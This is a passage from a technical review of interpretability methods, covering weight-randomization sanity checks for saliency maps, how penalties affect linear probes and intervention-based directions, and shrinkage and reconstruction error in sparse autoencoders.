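Yeh and colleagues ran a weaker version of the weight test, randomizing only the last layer of a ResNet-50. With signed scores, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.17 for the raw gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, so the smoothed maps changed slightly more. With absolute values, it was 0.57 for the raw gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, so the smoothed maps changed slightly less. For the explanation they had optimized to minimize infidelity on blanked-out squares, the correlation with absolute values was 0.28. A map that predicts the model's responses better can therefore depend more visibly on the last layer, but light smoothing didn't have that effect.

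Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a small classifier, MobileNetV2, to recognize crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They then randomized the whole network in stages and measured the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomization on 40 images, using absolute gradients for SmoothGrad.

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
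| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad "partly fails this check" because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the map cannot depend only on the image, because randomizing more blocks caused the sharp fall in the third row. It seems to depend on learned weights in the middle of the network, and much less on those used to distinguish between diseases. The experiment did not include raw gradient maps for comparison, so the partial failure may not be due to smoothing.

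SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on discoloured tissue in 61% to 64% of the images of diseased leaves, compared with 28% to 32% for Grad-CAM. Discoloured spots contrast strongly with the leaf around them, so a method that responds mainly to contrast would highlight them too. SmoothGrad's higher percentage therefore doesn't establish that it finds what the network uses to diagnose the disease.

### Stability scores on a random network

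Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity and max-sensitivity during the weight randomization test. The table gives the average of each measure over ten images for integrated gradients without the multiplication. Inception's middle and upper layers form three groups of blocks, and the randomization starts from the top.

| Layers randomized | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
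| Last layer | 0.000002 | 0.28 |
| Top group as well | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Second group as well | 17,916 | 0.36 |
| Third group as well | 14,483 | 0.36 |
| Whole network | 3,497 | 0.30 |

Max-sensitivity was 0.26 for the trained network, 0.30 for the fully random one, and at most 0.41 for the partly randomized networks in between. A random network's maps can therefore be about as stable under small input changes as a trained network's, and it would be hard to tell from these scores alone which network had been trained.

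Infidelity rose enormously, but it doesn't reliably detect randomization either. It fell at the first step, when only the last layer was random. When the researchers repeated the test on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, infidelity stayed negligible (below $10^{-16}$) throughout and max-sensitivity hardly moved, even though the maps changed almost completely. Infidelity compares a map with the network that produced it, so an accurate map of a random network gets a good score. Detecting the randomization requires comparing the maps of two networks.

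Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that infidelity rose on Inception because random weights made the function rougher, an effect they note depends on how the weights are drawn. Replacing ReLU with softplus brought infidelity back down. Larger outputs from the random network would also raise infidelity.

### When the right map doesn't change

The tests assume that a good map of the trained network would differ from the map of a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this may be false for standard datasets. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, and a trained network should too. The maps then match, but this doesn't count against the method that produced them. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the centre, may cause the same problem.

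Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the trained model and the images used to test it. They define the effect of training on the map $S$ of an image $x$ as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the probability is the chance that the image came from that task. Adebayo and colleagues' test uses only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which the relevant part of the image is known and differs from its most obvious part.

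In one task, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backprop's maps for this network differed clearly from those for a random one, even on intact digits. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to identify only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided Backprop and the raw gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label.

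These experiments show that Guided Backprop can depend on the trained model. But they use artificial tasks and rely on inspecting example maps. Someone debugging an ordinary photograph classifier still gets a map that looks much the same when the weights are random. The stronger conclusion is that passing the test means little, because both methods pass on suitable tasks, which gives no reason to prefer either.

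### Noise and surviving activations

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. They took each map's 30 highest-scoring patches and replaced them one by one with blurred copies. If a map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the score fell faster for Guided Backprop than for the raw gradient or integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop does worse on the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, also beat the gradient methods.

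Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of occlusion test is also imperfect. Blurring a patch full of edges changes the image much more than blurring a patch of clear sky, so an edge detector might do well on the test without using the model. The disagreement between the two tests is still a problem for anyone who treats either as a measure of overall quality.

Binder and colleagues identify two reasons for it, and the first bears directly on smoothing. SSIM contains the factor

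$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Independent noise raises the variances but not the covariance, so noisy maps look dissimilar. Suppose two maps share a pattern with variance 1 and each has independent noise with variance 3. Ignoring $C$, the factor is 1/4. Smoothing that cuts the noise variance to 1 raises it to 1/2, even though the networks and the shared pattern are the same as before. A correlation behaves in the same way, which may account for part of the rise from 0.57 to 0.62 in Yeh and colleagues' test.

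The second reason is that random upper layers leave much of a network's behaviour intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the water in a photograph of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the water blank whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a single unit with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs. They prove that if every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

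Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should also stay similar. They conclude that the similarity score can be used to tell whether randomization affects a map at all, but not to rank two methods that both pass. High similarity scores after randomizing only the last layer, as in the experiments on ResNet-50 and crop diseases, are therefore weak evidence against SmoothGrad.

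### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct for noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. They also randomized the network from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remained beneath random ones. SSIM rose strongly for the raw gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed for Guided Backprop. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods look better than they should have, but it explained only a small part of their lead. The widest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

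Their other revision avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. An edge detector would score 0. This test ranked Guided Backprop above the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed one of the best-known results. But in some settings it also ranked SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP slightly below a map of pure noise, so its rankings warrant as much caution as the old ones.

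Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, measuring whether their results stayed the same under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the revised tests usually scored higher than the original, but no version scored above 0.74. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat under randomization, so every method, including Guided Backprop, passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

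Similarity measures can also err in the opposite direction, by making changed maps look alike. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that produces its own smooth map with no negative scores. After full randomization, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps was 0.109, about what chance would give, yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963. Cosine similarity is high whenever two maps vary little around the same large average. For example, if every score is 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cosine similarity is about 0.96, although the two maps have no pattern in common.

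Researchers have responded to these problems in different ways. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports the absolute rank correlation and edge directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM but treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting models, repeats the test with five random networks and checks the differences for statistical significance, so the result doesn't depend on one draw of random weights.

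### What passing establishes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same position on maps for a weather model. Passing them is necessary only under certain assumptions. The randomization must change how the network treats the image in question, the correct maps for the two networks must differ, and the similarity measure must detect that difference despite noise or a shared background. If these assumptions hold and a map still doesn't change, it is safe to reject that map for debugging.

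Passing the randomization test rules out much less than failing it does. A method could use a network's weights as a random seed and return a picture of static. For any one network, the picture would be the same for every input and on every run, so its max-sensitivity would be zero. Changing the weights would change the static completely, so the method would pass both the stability test and the randomization test with about the best score possible. The picture would depend entirely on the trained model but contain no information about which pixels the model uses. The same limit applies to comparable controls for other tools, such as probes trained on random labels and SAEs trained on random networks.

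## Whether regularized probes find directions the model uses

A linear probe can fail in much the same way as a saliency map that looks the same for a random network. Its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the network's activations, since a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can learn a lot from labelled examples alone. The usual remedy is to regularize the probe by limiting its weights during fitting. This tends to make the fitted direction more reproducible, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the model uses that direction.

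### Reading a property or learning it

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that no language model could have encoded. Their *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one part of speech for all its occurrences. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", the probe must label every "dog" an adverb, which it can do only by memorizing the assignment. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

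The table gives results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
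| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Even the plain linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Restricting it to rank 10, so that it uses only ten directions in activation space to score the 45 tags, lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones, so most of what the probe lost was capacity to memorize. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, made the hidden-layer probe slightly less selective. Training on fewer sentences increased selectivity, as did the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

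Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to decode from the first layer, and that identity is often enough to predict the word's part of speech.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) confirmed this in *Probing via Prompting* by repeating the task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 48.8% with the trained model and 35.8% with the random one. They also tested a method that uses a learned prefix to make the model itself produce the tag. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared. But it did best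 when the control was the random model, where it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The other two methods got 39% and 48%.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) replace such controls with a Bayesian calculation in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. Penalizing squared weights is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower Gaussian. For each type of probe and each penalty, they calculate the *evidence*, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over probes with weights drawn from that Gaussian. The evidence is low for a very flexible type of probe, because its probability is spread over many possible labellings, and for a very rigid one, because it can't fit the observed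 labels.

Across 28 tasks, random activations never had more evidence than trained ones. Linear probes overfitted when the penalty was too weak, and when every weight had its own penalty, the best probe for English parts of speech had many weights near zero. This gives a principled reason to regularize, but only for predicting labels, because the calculation doesn't include the model's own behaviour.

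### Readable but unused

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares what probes can read with what affects the output in a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch of the image with more than 90% accuracy, but copying in that patch's activations from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from object patches, but copying such a patch's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

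Researchers who decode brain signals have the same problem. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes a chain in which one signal influences a second, and the second drives the response. Adding the first signal to a decoder that already has the second doesn't improve it, although the first is also a cause. A signal can also help the decoder without influencing the response. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model, where only about 12% of the SAE features most aligned with a truth probe were among those that most affected the output.

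These results show that a good probe can find a direction the model doesn't use, but they don't show whether the way the probe was fitted is partly responsible. Emneby and colleagues argue in *Pretty Linear Liars* that it is, at least for probes that predict a number.

### How a penalty changes the weights

*Ordinary least squares* (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the data. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The effect is easiest to see along the *principal directions* of the activations, a set of perpendicular directions chosen so that positions along any two of them are uncorrelated. The fitting problem then splits into a separate one for each direction, which is to find the weight $w$ that minimizes

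$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $z_j$ is the position of example $j$ along the direction and $f_j$ is its target value, both measured from their averages. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum z_j f_j$, and dividing through by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target and $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance along the direction. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the OLS weight.

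For a direction unrelated to the target, the sample covariance between the two is typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ in size by chance, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction and $\sigma_f$ is that of the target. OLS divides this covariance by $\sigma_v^2$, so the weight is typically about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$ in size, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero.

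For example, take 8,000 examples, a target with variance 1, and three directions.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | OLS weight | Ridge weight, $\lambda/n = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, used by the model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Quiet, unused | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| Quiet, used by the model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

OLS gives its largest weight to the unused direction, whose covariance is due to chance. A language model's activations may have thousands of such directions. A thousand like this one would have a combined weight of about 35, which is 140 times the weight on the loud direction, so the probe would point almost entirely along directions the model doesn't use.

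Ridge regression removes nearly all of the noise and barely changes the weight on the high-variance direction, but it also removes 91% of the weight on the low-variance direction that the model uses. That direction's covariance is about nine times what chance would typically produce, so it is clearly not noise. The penalty shrinks the weight anyway because the shrinkage depends only on how much the activations vary along a direction.

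A probe can have this problem and still decode accurately. An unused direction typically adds $w^2\sigma_v^2 = 1/8000$ to the variance of the OLS probe's predictions, however little the activations vary along it. A low-variance direction can therefore dominate the probe's weights while harming its predictions no more than a high-variance one.

### Directions trained on interventions

To check a probe's direction, Emneby and colleagues compare it with one found by *distributed alignment search* (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, designed DAS to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It uses the same kind of swap as Emneby and colleagues' birth-year test, overwriting a base input's activation along a direction $v$ of length 1 with a source input's value:

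$$\tilde a = a_{\mathrm{base}} + \left(v^{\top}a_{\mathrm{source}} - v^{\top}a_{\mathrm{base}}\right)v$$

DAS starts from one or more random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match, as closely as possible, what the algorithm would give with the source's value. The network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. DAS found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and overwriting them changed the output as predicted every time. DAS also scored perfectly on a direction that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this direction encoded the identities of the two words and did not separately represent the relation between them. Perfect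 control over the output therefore doesn't establish what a direction represents.

### Results on a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested their argument on two models. The first is a four-layer transformer trained on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the network must track the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities are the target. Because the process is fully known, the correct output is known for any values of these probabilities. The second model is Llama-2-7B on the birth-year task, where the output is the decade the model expects, from 0 to 9.

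For each model, they fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. Decoding error is the mean squared error on the data used for fitting. DAS isn't trained to decode, so its decoding error comes from a linear readout fitted along its directions.

| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
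| Toy transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the OLS probe recovered the three probabilities almost perfectly, but steering with it barely changed the output. The ridge probe's intervention loss was about 110 times lower and nearly matched that of DAS.

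The improvement on Llama-2-7B was smaller. The loss was 13.7 without any intervention, and the ridge probe roughly halved it. The model's expected decade was typically 3.7 decades from the source person's before the intervention and 2.7 decades after it. DAS, which was trained on this task, reduced that error only to 2.5 decades, so most of the remaining error may come from trying to control birth year with a single direction at one layer.

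The angles are harder to explain by the choice of the best penalty. The ridge direction was 26.3° from the DAS direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always within 3° of perpendicular. Emneby and colleagues used interventions only to choose among about a dozen ridge probes, all fitted purely to decode.

Their measurements also support the explanation. They used half of the Llama prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure each direction's covariance with birth year. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. They also ran DAS on only the 100 principal directions with the largest OLS weights, to look for a combination that affected the output, and found none.

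Swapping one person's value along the OLS direction for another's is a fair test of whether Llama-2-7B gets birth year from that direction, even though activations barely vary along it and the swap hardly changes them. If the model did get birth year from there, it would have to rely on those small differences, so swapping them would change its answer.

Chance covariance can't explain the toy result, because the data include every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, and so have no sampling noise. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ still held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open where this direction's covariance with the target comes from, but whatever its source, dividing the covariance by so small a variance inflates it.

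### The choice of penalty

As the penalty increased, intervention loss fell and then rose again on both models, while decoding error on the fitting data rose throughout. On Llama-2-7B, the best penalty was $\lambda = 10{,}000$ with 8,000 prompts, so $\lambda/n$ was 1.25. A penalty of this size halves the weight on a direction with variance 1.25. In the three-direction example, it would reduce the weight on the quiet direction that the model uses to less than 1% of its OLS value.

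The formula gives one possible reason for the later rise. Under a very large penalty, the divisor is nearly the same for every direction, so the weights become proportional to the covariances. Chance covariance is largest along high-variance directions. The highest-variance principal direction in the Llama activations had a variance of 25,570. With a standardized target and 8,000 prompts, its chance covariance would typically be about 1.8, which is larger than the real covariance of 1 in the example. Strengthening a weak penalty therefore keeps noise in low-variance directions from dominating the probe, but strengthening it too far may let in noise from high-variance ones. At the penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, the ridge probe largely ignored the highest-variance direction.

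The ridge probe's success depends on using interventions to choose the penalty. Decoding error on the data used for fitting is always lowest with no penalty, since OLS minimizes it by definition. Error on new data is a better guide, but it isn't reliable. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts on Llama-2-7B, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on the remaining prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so the more faithful probe also decoded new prompts better. On the toy transformer, however, the OLS probe decoded held-out sequences about eleven times more accurately than the ridge probe but was useless for steering, so choosing by held-out error would have selected the wrong probe.

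The evidence covers one property in one language model and a toy example. The derivation applies to continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers. It also shows only that OLS is prone to a particular error. The claim that ridge regression finds a direction the model uses rests on experiments, as Emneby and colleagues acknowledge.

### Interventions that mislead

The comparison also relies on DAS, which can fail too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a direction can control the output even though the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but the later layers would respond if it changed.

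Copying either coordinate from A to B doesn't change the output. But copying the value along the diagonal between them moves B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which activates the second coordinate and changes the output. Because DAS searches for directions that change the output, it could select this diagonal and make it look as if the model stores the property there. Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task.

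Emneby and colleagues tried to limit this risk by copying only values that occur in the source activation. That isn't a complete safeguard, because the diagonal value in the example also occurs naturally, but the resulting activation (0, 1) does not. It probably helps more that they intervened on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions there are less prone to the illusion.

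Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and shifts along the difference between two averages all moved activations away from their usual distribution. This displacement is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but if it activates a normally inactive pathway, it can falsely confirm that the model uses a direction.

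The agreement between ridge regression and DAS is more convincing because the two methods are prone to different errors. In the two-coordinate example, a ridge probe would put all its weight on the first coordinate, which the model ignores, because the second doesn't vary with the property. An intervention would expose this mistake.

### Probes for yes-or-no properties

Most probes use *logistic regression* to estimate the probability that a yes-or-no property holds, such as whether a statement is true. Without a penalty on the weights, a logistic probe may have no best solution. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, doubling all the weights moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit.

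In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the penalty for such a probe by its accuracy on held-out data. To measure stability to changes in the training data, they refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time, and compared the directions by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). The median similarity across 18 model-dataset combinations was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. In their idealized model, with two probes fitted to independent samples, these values would mean that noise makes up 10% and 19% of the probe's squared length. The refitted probes shared most of their training data, so the true proportions are probably higher.

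Their main steering test can't show whether the more stable direction is also more faithful. They added the probe's direction to the activations until the probe's output matched the desired answer. This worked in every setting they list, but moving an activation along a probe's direction raises that probe's score by construction. They also had a language model judge text that Llama-type models produced under steering. Their probe controlled sentiment better than a rival method, but that comparison didn't vary the penalty.

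Accuracy may also be of little help in choosing a penalty. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty on a probe for hallucinations (false statements by a language model) by a factor of 10,000, and the probe's detection score changed by at most 0.8%. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct the hallucinations.

The closest test of Emneby and colleagues' argument for yes-or-no properties comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They use a family of directions

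$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of the within-class variation, the weight is the difference in averages divided by the variance plus $\lambda$, much as in ridge regression. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ turns towards $\Delta\mu$ itself.

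They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction separated the classes and how far it moved the output towards the concept. A stronger push usually has more effect, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average within-class variance, while steering was best when $\lambda$ was roughly 10 to 300 times that variance. In a wider check across ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was as close to $\Delta\mu$ as the best detecting direction, or closer, in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$.

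The best direction for detecting a signal can differ from the best direction for steering it even without sampling noise, so more data wouldn't remove the difference. Emneby and colleagues cite a 2014 finding from neuroimaging that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. If one channel carries a signal plus interference and another carries only the interference, subtracting the second from the first gives a cleaner reading. The best detector therefore needs the second channel, even though changing that channel doesn't affect the signal.

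In both Sadeghi and Becker's results and those on Llama-2-7B, the best penalty for intervening is larger than the best one for decoding. The results agree less about whether a penalty can be too large. For truthfulness, no direction steered clearly better than $\Delta\mu$, the direction a probe approaches as the penalty grows to infinity. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than $\Delta\mu$. When the researchers used the same texts for detecting and steering, however, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

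Their steering measure is also weaker than intervention faithfulness, since it records how far the output moves, not whether it moves by the predicted amount. And they calculated their directions from a formula, so the results may not hold for trained logistic probes. For some concepts, the choice of method may hardly matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic probes with $\Delta\mu$ and found nearly the same direction for compassion, with average cosine similarities of 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty on the Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

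## What sparsity penalties leave out of a model's activations

A ridge penalty can shrink a probe's weight on a direction that the model uses, because activations vary little along it. Sparsity penalties cause a related problem in SAEs. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few features at a time, and the sparsity penalty weakens some features and removes others. Every training run uses the same penalty, so agreement between runs would not reveal the distortion.

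*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters.

### How a penalty shrinks features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations $c$ from an activation vector $a$, and a decoder, which turns them back into an approximation $\hat a$:

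$$c = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,c + b$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions, $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the oldest design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, and training minimizes

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

An *L1 penalty* grows with the total amount of feature activation. Researchers usually fix the length of every feature's direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

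In the simplest case, the model's activation is a single number $a$, the SAE has one feature with activation $c$, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The loss is then $(a - c)^2 + 0.2c$. Its derivative, $-2(a - c) + 0.2$, is zero at $c = a - 0.1$, so the SAE represents an activation of 1.0 as 0.9. This effect, called *shrinkage*, can remove a feature entirely. For an activation of 0.08, the formula gives −0.02, but feature activations can't be negative, so the best value is 0.

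A fixed penalty for each active feature doesn't cause shrinkage. Suppose the penalty is 0.01. Representing an activation $a$ exactly adds 0.01 to the loss, and leaving the feature off adds $a^2$, so the feature stays on at full strength whenever $a$ is above 0.1.

| Activation | With L1 penalty of 0.2 | With fixed charge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
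| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Newer designs avoid shrinkage in several ways. A *JumpReLU* SAE is trained with a fixed penalty for each active feature. It leaves activations above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A *TopK* SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, while *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs get more features than others. The gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one calculation to decide which features are active and another to set their strength, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first.

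None of these designs is meant to keep every weak feature. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can even drop a strong one. If three features have activations of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9, it drops the third, but it would keep a feature at 0.08 on an input where that is one of the two largest activations. It selects features only by the size of their activations, not by how much the model relies on them.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the original activation vectors. Omitted features could account for this even if the SAEs did not shrink the features they captured. If an SAE misses only a component that has 19% of a vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the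 original.

### How much the missing part matters

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum posts, expresses the damage from reconstruction error as an equivalent reduction in training compute. Inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate comes from scaling curves, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. On such a curve, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but the usual "loss recovered" score counts them equally. Studying a circuit of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage.

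In reply, Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that compute is a good measure, but added that an SAE should also be judged by how well people can explain when its features activate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find and that researchers don't know how to evaluate SAEs. Nanda guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

The harm from a reconstruction error may depend on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small with about 2 million tokens of text, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the originals. Gurnee measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because reconstructions of the residual stream changed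 the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random points were a poor comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, but Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, and the model is less sensitive to errors of that kind. They instead used the difference between two activations from unrelated text or, in another version, between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

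They also corrected a flaw in an earlier attempt at a realistic baseline, which moved each activation towards another one. This partly subtracts the original activation, and they found that the subtraction increased the effect on the output.

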